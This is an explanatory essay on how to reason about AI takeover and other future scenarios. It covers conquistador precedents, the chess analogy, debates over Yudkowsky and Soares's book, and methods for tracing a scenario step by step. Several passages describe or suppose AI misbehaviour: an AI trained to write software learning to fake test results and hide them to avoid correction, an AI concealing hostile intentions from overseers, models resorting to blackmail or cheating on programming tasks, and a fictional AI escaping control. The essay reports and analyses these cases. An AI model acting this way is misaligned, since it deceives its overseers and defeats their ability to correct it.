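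Christiano's main objection was that an AI doesn't need to be a brilliant long-range planner to be dangerous. If a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when the software seems to work, the AI may learn to fake the measurements. Suppose the company discovers some of the fakes weeks later and trains the AI not to produce them. The AI may then learn to be honest, or to fake only what nobody will ever discover. In the second case it has a long-term goal that nobody wanted, and it can use its great skill at short tasks to avoid correction. If many systems behave like this, the AI tools that people rely on for defence may not defend them.

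Edelman thought this was possible but doubted that companies would overlook the problem for so long, since a dishonest AI would cost its owner money, much as a dishonest employee would. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at around 10% to 20%, so he too thought it probably would not happen. They disagreed mostly about whether people would notice the faults early enough to fix them.

A simple model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows that crowds can be unpredictable because two almost identical ones can behave very differently. A hundred people are standing in a square. One of them will riot whatever happens, a second will riot if at least one other person does, a third if at least two others do, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. Suppose instead that the second person needs two other rioters rather than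 one. The first person then riots alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others.

The model supports Barak and Edelman in one respect, because nobody can measure everyone's threshold well enough to know which crowd they are facing. It also shows that a small push can sometimes have a large effect, so it may be possible to destabilize a society even if it is hard to steer. A planner can cope with a lot of unpredictability by acting, observing the result and adjusting, without forecasting very far ahead. An AI that could do this faster than its opponents might gain more from its speed than from any long-range plan.

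### Three conquests by small forces

Small groups have sometimes taken control of huge societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city rose up and drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 warriors from peoples who resented the Aztecs. By then, smallpox had killed many people on every side. After the city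 fell, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of their allies too.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Afonso de Albuquerque used forces of around a thousand Portuguese to capture important ports around the Indian Ocean. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and disease played no part in his success.

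Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer much of the world with better technology and diplomacy, even if its advantage is slight. On this view, one group of people with AI advisers might defeat another, and the advisers might end up in charge. An AI takeover therefore might not look like a war between humans and robots.

These cases are a serious problem for the argument from friction. Cortés won even though he knew almost nothing about Mexico, depended on people whose interests differed from his, made bad mistakes and had to fight a Spanish army that came to arrest him. The conquerors also improvised, which counts against the idea that elaborate foresight is necessary. Lee's expectation that others will have similar tools is less comforting given that Albuquerque beat opponents who were about as well armed as he was.

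After readers objected that he had underestimated disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests may require a time of chaos. He withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories, and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. But the need for allies is harder to dismiss. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán. Their achievement was to direct a much larger force and keep control of it afterwards.

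Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes, saying that the conquistadors did not have many failures, but some were notable. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the army sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains, took about 600 men to the same region in 1539 and died three years later without finding an empire to conquer.

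Albuquerque did not complete his plan either. He needed the port of Aden to stop rival merchants from sending spices through the Red Sea, but his attack on it in 1513 failed. The rival trade recovered within a few decades. He disrupted the old system very effectively but never brought it fully under Portuguese control.

Cortés and Pizarro probably had an easier time because their opponents were centralized. A stranger who captured an Aztec or Inca emperor could give orders through the existing system. The Maya had many small states with no common ruler, and the Spaniards did not conquer the last of them until 1697. Even in Peru, where Pizarro captured the emperor almost at once, the Spaniards needed another 40 years to subdue Inca resistance. If the same is true of AI, we should worry more about a company or government that lets one system run everything than about a country where power is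 spread among thousands of institutions.

### Resistance to gradual change

In some scenarios, people gradually hand over jobs, decisions and eventually government to AI systems, until they no longer have any influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two accounts of this kind, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, as if society would only watch it happen.

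Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, lists several processes that the accounts neglect. People who lose their jobs or independence may organize against AI, while those who earn a living from it organize to defend it. Countries will respond differently, so disempowerment may not spread evenly from the United States to the European Union and China. Early decisions, such as whether companies publish their models or keep them private, can be hard to reverse. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, and others will resent a machine telling them what to do.

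Resistance has already had some effect. American screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, and their new contract limits how studios can use AI in writing scripts. Jedlička's older examples had mixed results. The government used soldiers and hangings to suppress the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the factories kept their machines. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that those machines did not return on the same scale.

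So these scenarios should model resistance, but we can't assume that it succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, and expect security forces with AI to put it down. The farm labourers had some power because farmers needed them for the harvest and could not watch every barn. Workers whom nobody needs, facing a government that can watch everyone, would have much less power. Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is less certain than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but he doesn't estimate how much less. He also says that his argument doesn't rule out an attempted takeover, and concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to foresee social upheavals or set them off.

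He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change the course of AI before anyone has built such a system. A forecast of catastrophe might defeat itself by provoking a ban. But expectations can also speed up what people fear. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to produce the American one, and American leaders went on building it after they learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

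## When an outcome can be predicted without its route

Anyone who plays against the chess program Stockfish can expect to lose, although nobody can predict which moves will beat them. A person who could predict the moves would play as well as Stockfish. Many people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world use this comparison to answer the charge of actualization neglect. They admit they can't describe the steps but don't think they need to.

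Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an outcome can be predicted without its route. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". It is hard to say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, since it might use technology not yet invented, but they think it is easy to say that it would win. Some predictions clearly work this way. For example, nobody can track the molecules in an ice cube, but everyone knows that it will melt in hot water.

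### The story of Sable

Part of the book is a story in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI, Sable, that escapes the company's control and wipes out humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted a plausible plot that was easy to write. They add that the danger feels more real to some people once they have pictured one way it could happen.

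Picturing an event also raised the estimates in Carroll's election experiment, so a reader who finishes the story more worried may not have learned anything new. Yudkowsky and Soares partly guard against this by saying that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they also describe the ending as their best guess about what is physically possible, which is a much weaker claim than that it will happen. *Resources for Part II*, another page on the site, says the story is not a prediction, because a few choices that each seem plausible can together make a particular path very unlikely.

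Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because so many paths lead to it. A breakthrough in long-term memory might produce a far more general AI. Progress might instead stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually while people patch each fault, until AI systems acting together can push humans aside. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story of their own. In their experience, hopeful stories make the AI unrealistically weak or easy to control.

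Writing such a story is a useful exercise, but a collection of them can't show what share of futures end badly. Authors choose which stories to write, so a hundred stories by people who expect ruin would mostly end in ruin. The paths above also all require that someone builds AI systems that can overpower humanity, that the systems' goals conflict with human survival, and that nobody stops them in time. As with the driverless lorries that all needed the same change in the law, adding more paths that need these steps can't raise the risk above the chance that all the steps happen.

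### Why the chess prediction is safe

Chess players have ratings based on their past results. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the number of points by which the opponent's rating is higher. A player who is 400 points behind should score about 9%. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which gives them roughly one chance in 1.3 million. The formula is only a rough guide when the gap is so large, but even a big error would leave Stockfish the clear favourite.

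The formula assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. titotal won about 90% of games when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed around 50 games to win one.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a very capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that an amateur who starts with an extra queen can win. If people discovered a dangerous AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and computers, their advantage in resources might be too large for its intelligence to overcome.

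Later chess programs weaken this reply. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best response, so when it is far behind it tends not to set traps that only a flawed player would fall into. The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces. One that started without a knight won 24 of 31 games against grandmasters. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that its author almost always loses to a version that starts without its queen.

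Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which people started with an extra rook. Leela won 18 of them by making the positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. No one with an accuracy score below 97% beat it, and some people who scored above 90% lost.

A large enough handicap still decides a chess game, since even a perfect player can't win with only a king. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that playing without a queen would cut the program AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to 1500, far below a grandmaster's. The author correctly concludes that superintelligence isn't omnipotence, but Leela's results show that we can't find out how large a handicap has to be to decide the game by testing a program that never learned to overcome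 one.

### What carries over to a superintelligence

Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, so people reason from other contests, which support different predictions. Humans dominate chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are stronger. But Grace observes that elephants don't rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Neither of Grace's examples is very close to a contest with a superintelligence, because elephants have no plans involving gnats, and the gap between two people is tiny compared with the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

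Grace is more convincing about where human power comes from. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Accumulated knowledge and cooperation explain most of that difference. The Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce for several years after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it. An AI somewhat smarter than any person might therefore be much weaker than a whole society. But Grace expects AI systems to be very good at absorbing human knowledge and coordinating with one another, so a large group of them might not lack these advantages.

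The size of the skill gap is also uncertain, and a definition can hide this. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a superintelligence that tried to take over would probably succeed, because the word implies an ability to overcome obstacles. But the definition also makes it harder to know whether an AI that excels at mathematics and programming is a superintelligence.

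The rules of chess prevent the losing player from unplugging the computer. In a real conflict, people could cut off an AI's power or, as Barak and Edelman emphasize, use other AI systems against it. The AI would have more options too, such as copying itself, bribing people or inventing a weapon. titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology favour the more intelligent side. A real conflict also has more possible outcomes than chess, since an AI that won might leave people alive but powerless.

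A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard it is to give AI the right goals, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The chess comparison helps only with the first question, by making it plausible that an AI would defeat us if it were better than people at everything that matters in a conflict and didn't start from too weak a position. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build such an AI or that it will try to defeat us.

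### Asking "how exactly?"

Sceptics often ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone. Someone suggests swarms of microscopic machines, a sceptic explains why those wouldn't work, and the first person replies that this misses the point because the AI would find another way. It might, since ruling out one route leaves the others open. But if the failure of a suggested route doesn't count against the claim that an AI would kill everyone, the suggestion can't have been much of a reason to believe that claim.

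Adding a route to a prediction can't make it more probable, but it can show that at least one route exists and give people something to check.

Knowing the route also helps people decide what to do. In published stories about an AI takeover, humanity dies from engineered diseases and drones, from microbes built out of mirror-image molecules, from nuclear missiles, or after machines use up the farmland and drinking water. Governments could make laboratories check orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against the diseases but not the missiles. People who want to ban the development of superintelligence need these details less, because a ban that worked would block all of these routes.

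Some people who think they know a workable route refuse to describe it. They worry that malicious people would learn from it, or that it would end up in the training data of future AI systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't check a secret route, so they shouldn't give it much weight.

### The charge that the theory can't be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of defending a theory that no evidence could refute (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They argue that the theory makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

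Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could make anyone look dangerous. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence of what they call "alien drives", including AI models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is human rather than alien. A commenter discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the distinction matters little, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous. Another argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so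 a logical argument can give reason for concern before anyone has an example.

Friendly chatbots are evidence against a theory only to the extent that its rivals predict them more strongly. Suppose someone gives each of two theories a 50% probability. According to the first, AI is easy to make safe, so there is a 99% chance that today's chatbots will usually seem friendly. According to the second, AI becomes dangerous only when it is powerful, so the chance is 90%. After seeing friendly chatbots, the person should lower the probability of the second theory from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%.

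So if Yudkowsky and Soares hold a theory like the second one, friendly chatbots are weak evidence against it. But because such a theory fits almost anything today's chatbots might do, their bad behaviour gives it little support either. Confidence in it has to come from the abstract arguments that Barnett and colleagues find weak.

Part of the theory is testable, though. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't reliably get the behaviour they train for, and researchers have seen examples for decades. A commenter in the same discussion cites a 1998 paper about a simulated cyclist. Its designers rewarded it for riding toward a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. The commenter mentions this to deny Yudkowsky credit for the discovery, but the example supports that part of his argument. It is much weaker evidence that a similar mistake would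 lead an AI to kill everyone.

### How many chances people would have to intervene

A longer route may give people more opportunities to prevent the outcome. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to spend time at an intermediate level of power, like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. During that period people could notice problems and fix them, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That record looks less reassuring since AI agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, but developers can still correct many faults after release.

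Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so the comparison can't show whether slow growth would make them safer. Slow growth would help if the owners learned something useful about adult dragons by watching young ones.

If people have n independent chances to stop a scenario, and each succeeds with probability q, the scenario goes ahead with probability

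(1 − q)ⁿ.

If there are ten independent opportunities to stop a scenario, each with a 20% chance of success, the scenario goes ahead about 11% of the time. But all ten may depend on somebody noticing the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI hides its intentions so well that nobody tries to stop it, and that otherwise each attempt has a 40% chance of success. Each opportunity still has a 20% chance on average, but the scenario now goes ahead about half the time.

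Volkswagen used this kind of concealment from 2008, when it began selling diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Every test gave regulators a chance to catch the cheating, but the same software defeated them all. The company admitted it in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on the road. One of titotal's readers similarly expects a hostile AI to stay hidden while it is weak. But concealment is also a step that can fail, and less capable systems may try it first and get caught.

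Events can also move too fast for people to respond. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before trading opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they made Sable's rise especially slow so that readers could follow it. As an example of a sudden leap, they mention the morning in August 1945 when the world learned about the atomic bomb. But the bomb surprised only people outside the project. Its builders had been working on it for years, and American leaders could have stopped them at any time. An AI project might also surprise the public even though the people running it had plenty of warning.

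Those people still have to want to stop. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course. In 1924, five workers at an American refinery died after exposure to the lead compound that companies added to petrol. The next year, doctors warned that leaded petrol would harm the public too. Drivers could see no immediate effect, the companies were making money, and the United States didn't completely ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996.

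### Arguments from incredulity

An AI without a body could harm people by paying or persuading others to act for it. Someone who can't see this step and concludes that such an AI couldn't harm anyone is making an argument from incredulity. AI Frontiers repeats an example from the book in which a language model with an account on the social network X asked for money to hire a server. It ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations, although a person helped run the account.

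In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways experts wrongly dismiss new technology. In a "failure of nerve", the expert has the relevant facts but doesn't accept the conclusion they support. In a "failure of imagination", the expert doesn't allow for a vital fact that hasn't been discovered yet.

One of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve is a 1926 argument against sending a rocket to the Moon. The scientist A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of material needs about 15,000 calories of energy to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, supplies less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive couldn't even lift itself. But a rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves the exhaust behind, so that fuel never has to escape. Bickerton had ruled out a step that the trip didn't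 require, and a Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959.

Clarke's best-known example of a failure of imagination is Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence against the route he knew, which was to split atoms by firing protons at them, as his colleagues had done. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it produced. His mistake was to assume the same of every other way of transforming atoms.

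In London, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of another route. If a neutron could split an atom that released two neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody knew of an element that behaved like this, and Szilard at first wrongly suspected beryllium. In December 1938, German chemists found that uranium splits, and a team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942.

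Before the discovery in uranium, the evidence supported neither Rutherford's dismissal nor a confident forecast of atomic power by the 1940s. Szilard had reduced the uncertainty to one missing step, but he couldn't know whether it occurred in nature. Rutherford may also have been less certain than he sounded. According to the historian John Jenkin, Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to monitor the subject because it might one day matter for defence.

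A failed search for a route is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search would have found one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists. If their search would find an existing route 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower their estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. If it would find one only 5% of the time, because the route depends on an undiscovered fact, their estimate should fall only to 49%. Rutherford understood atoms as well as anyone alive, but he couldn't find the route to atomic energy through uranium because nobody had yet discovered that uranium atoms can split.

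These stories show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often. Clarke looked for embarrassing dismissals, and people rarely write books about correct ones. For example, many physicists doubted two chemists who claimed in 1989 to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the result. Clarke was also sometimes too optimistic. In the same book, he predicted that people would be colonizing other planets by about 2000.

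### Precautions against unlikely events

After Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA kept the astronauts in quarantine until three weeks after their moonwalk. Scientists thought the astronauts were very unlikely to have brought back dangerous microbes, but an outbreak could have been terrible and the quarantine was fairly cheap. Justifying it didn't require anyone to work out how a lunar microbe might infect a person, or to believe that one probably would.

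A precaution is worth its cost, on a simple calculation, if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and c is the cost of the precaution. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, a measure that halves the risk is worth up to $500 million. If the chance is one in 100,000, it is worth only $5 million. The scenario is unlikely in both cases, but the precaution that makes sense is very different.

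A sceptic in the discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* guesses that the chance of a single AI or person dominating everyone else within ten years is less than 0.001%. If that were instead the chance of an AI killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be about 80,000. Governments spend a lot of money to prevent fewer deaths than that, so even someone this sceptical could support some precautions. Another commenter is surprised by such confidence, since nobody can be sure where the point of no return is.

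The calculation doesn't make the disaster more likely. People who decide to prepare for it may start talking as if it were coming, and opponents who think it far-fetched may reject even cheap precautions. Precautions can also do harm, as when the superpowers kept missiles ready to launch at short notice in case of a surprise attack. People can invent any number of disasters, so a large imagined loss isn't enough to justify an expensive response. Justifying one also requires some evidence about p, even if it is only enough to tell one in 1,000 from one in a billion.

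### When the route can be left out

American officials can predict that tens of thousands of people will die on the roads next year without describing a single crash, because similar numbers died in previous years. The ice cube prediction relies on a well-tested law of physics instead of past records. In both cases, the forecaster has evidence that connects the starting conditions to the outcome, whatever happens in between.

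Evidence for predicting an outcome without its route has to come from cases that resemble the new one in the ways that matter. Stockfish's record against people who start with equal pieces didn't show what would happen when it played without its queen, and a few games without the queen didn't show what a program specially trained to play that way could do. There is no close precedent for a conflict with a superintelligence, so a forecaster who leaves out the route should be less confident than a chess player who expects to lose to Stockfish.

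A forecaster can also reasonably omit the part of a route that has many alternatives, provided they estimate the steps that all the alternatives share. For example, they could decline to guess which weapon an AI would use and still explain why people would build the AI, why its goals would conflict with ours, and why people wouldn't stop it. Refusing to explain those steps on the grounds that nobody can predict a chess champion's moves would be actualization neglect.

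How much detail a forecast needs also depends on its purpose. A government deciding whether to allow a superintelligence may need only a rough estimate of the danger. If it wants to know how soon the danger could arrive, or whether to spend money on screening DNA orders or on securing power stations, it has to look at particular routes.

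## How to trace a scenario step by step

Tracing a scenario means writing down a route to its outcome and estimating each step. The same order works for hopeful scenarios, fearful ones and policy plans:

1. State the outcome and a date, precisely enough that two people who disagree now would later agree on whether it happened.
2. Name the actor who would bring it about, and list its money, equipment, staff and legal powers. If nobody has to intend the outcome, describe the conditions that would produce it.
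3. Work backwards. Ask what has to happen just before the outcome, then just before that, until you reach something that already exists.
4. Mark what each step depends on, and which steps several routes share.
5. Give each step a base rate (how often comparable attempts have succeeded), a duration and a cost.
6. Add what rivals, regulators, customers and anyone who stands to lose would do in response.
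7. Look for other routes to the same outcome.
8. Write down which observations would change the estimate, and by how much.

Working backwards makes it harder to skip a step, because every event needs something earlier that could have caused it. It also seems to make people more cautious. In 2016 the psychologists Jessica Wiese, Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin reported that people who planned a project backwards from its completion expected to finish later than people who planned it forwards.

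### An AI-designed drug, from first trial to approval

Suppose a small company uses AI to design a drug for a lung disease, and a newspaper reports that the drug will soon save lives. A checkable version of the claim is that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve this drug by the end of 2036. The company plans to start its first trial in January 2027, which leaves ten years to win approval. It can afford the early trials but would need a richer partner to help pay for the last one.

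The FDA will normally approve the drug only if large Phase III trials confirm that it helps patients. Few investors will pay for Phase III trials without signs of benefit in a smaller Phase II trial. Before that, a Phase I trial has to show what dose people can tolerate. Companies have run thousands of these trials, so good base rates exist.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, published the success rates for 2011–2020 and the average durations in the table below. The rates for 2014–2023 come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated the average costs in 2016, and these are in 2013 dollars.

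| Step | Success rate, 2011–2020 | Success rate, 2014–2023 | Average time | Average cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: people tolerate the drug | 52.0% | 47% | 2.3 years | $25 million |
| Phase II: signs of benefit | 28.9% | 28% | 3.6 years | $59 million |
| Phase III: confirmed benefit | 57.8% | 55% | 3.3 years | $255 million |
| Regulator's approval | 90.6% | 92% | 1.3 years | A few million dollars in fees |
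| All four | 7.9% | 6.7% | 10.5 years | |

The newer rates cover 10,954 programmes, each testing one drug for one disease, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* Norstella suggests that success rates have fallen partly because companies are trying to treat harder diseases and partly because markets have become crowded. A company may abandon a drug that works if a rival has a better one, so a failure in the table doesn't always mean the drug didn't work.

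Phase II stops more drugs than any other step, so AI could help most there. If AI raised the Phase II success rate to 50% and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 7.9% to 13.6% using the older rates, or from 6.7% to 11.9% using the newer ones. About seven drugs in eight would still fail.

More drugs would also reach Phase III, the most expensive step. On the older rates, 26 of every 100 drugs would get there instead of 15. The industry's spending on trials would rise by about 30%, although spending per approved drug would fall by about a quarter.

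There is little evidence yet on whether AI raises the Phase II success rate. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-discovered molecules that had completed trials, and found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. Exactly four successes in ten would happen about 18% of the time if the true Phase II rate were the industry's usual 28%, and about 21% of the time if it were 50%, so the count gives almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other.

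Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI, did well in an early Phase II trial published in 2025. In the trial, 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost about 20 millilitres. But only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial mainly tested safety.

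The deadline makes approval less likely, because successful drugs took 10.5 years on average and the company has ten. If 45% of successful drugs met such a deadline, the chance of approval by the end of 2036 would be about 3%. The newspaper's claim also requires insurers to pay for the drug and doctors to prescribe it, and the table has no rates for those steps.

Rivals would respond too. If AI makes it easier for this company to design drugs, it probably does the same for competitors, who would then recruit the same patients. The company might give up if another drug reached the market first.

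But if the question is whether the FDA will approve any AI-designed drug for the disease, approval of any of those competitors would also count. If ten drugs each had an independent 6.7% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be about 50%. If all ten acted on the same biological target, though, and that target turned out not to affect the disease, they would all fail.

Trial results would change the estimate most. At the newer rates, passing Phase I raises a drug's chance of approval to 14%, and passing Phase II raises it to 51%.

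### Technologies that nobody has built

Nobody has built a machine that travels to another star and copies itself there, so forecasters can't learn from thousands of past attempts as drug developers can. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a three-step method for such cases. The first step is to choose one technology and define it concretely. The second is to state some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. The third is to estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

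Epoch AI, a research institute, was responding to claims like one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that a huge population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks AI could well improve very quickly once it has automated AI research. But it argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies are to build. Estimates of economic growth aren't enough, because we could know that world output will grow a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone can upload a brain.

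The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed and physically plausible design for something nobody can make yet. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation to show that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(m₀/m₁),

where m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel, m₁ is its mass without, and ln is the natural logarithm. A rocket has to reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the full rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, ignoring losses to air resistance and gravity. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore reject one route and recommend the other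 41 years before a rocket reached space.

Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before anyone did it. He got some details wrong, such as expecting crews to live on board.

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke each showed that a route existed, but they couldn't calculate when anyone would take it. That depended largely on when somebody would pay for big rockets, and the German army, which wanted a weapon, was the first to do so. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failures.

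More recent work applies the same approach to larger projects. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a published design for a self-copying probe with a method for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Epoch AI says Binder's work is the only public example it knows of that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI.

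A scenario involving a superintelligence may be impossible to trace directly, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would be able to do. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to model, such as a billion AI workers that are each as good as the best human experts. If these workers could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people who expect the technology soon would have to say what additional ability would make the difference.

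This is a good way to find an upper limit on the time only if the estimate includes all the slow steps. Binder starts with plenty of robot workers, so a full trace of his scenario would also have to cover who builds the robots, how long that takes and why anyone allows it.

### Policy plans written as stories

A policy proposal can sound sensible until someone tries to describe how it would work. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, recommends writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer mostly keeps asking "what happens next?" until the plan reaches its goal or gets stuck. The AI Futures Project also produced *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story.

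For example, many people want the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence. The writer Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage China's projects, sell China the technology or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Wanting to win the race is compatible with any of these very different policies.

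Retraining displaced workers makes sense if AI automates some jobs and creates others, as earlier technologies did. But in a scenario where AI can do all office work and is getting better at manual work, the author has to say which jobs the workers are retraining for.

The AI Futures Project also asks whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is doing what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. If two countries sign a treaty to slow AI development although both would gain by cheating, the author has to explain what stops them. One reader objected that the test assumes leaders are rational, when pride or whim often drives national policy. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always act in their own interest, but wants the author to give the reason when they don't.

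The method helped the group find a missing step in its own work. In a draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers then realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it. Working backwards from the agreement would also have revealed this dependency.

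The finished story is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction, although they think it is plausible enough to aim for. A reader who admired its detail pointed out that it seems to assume political leaders will see AI much as AI safety workers do by 2028. The reader also expected a government this worried to consider taking over the AI companies, but couldn't find that option in the plan.

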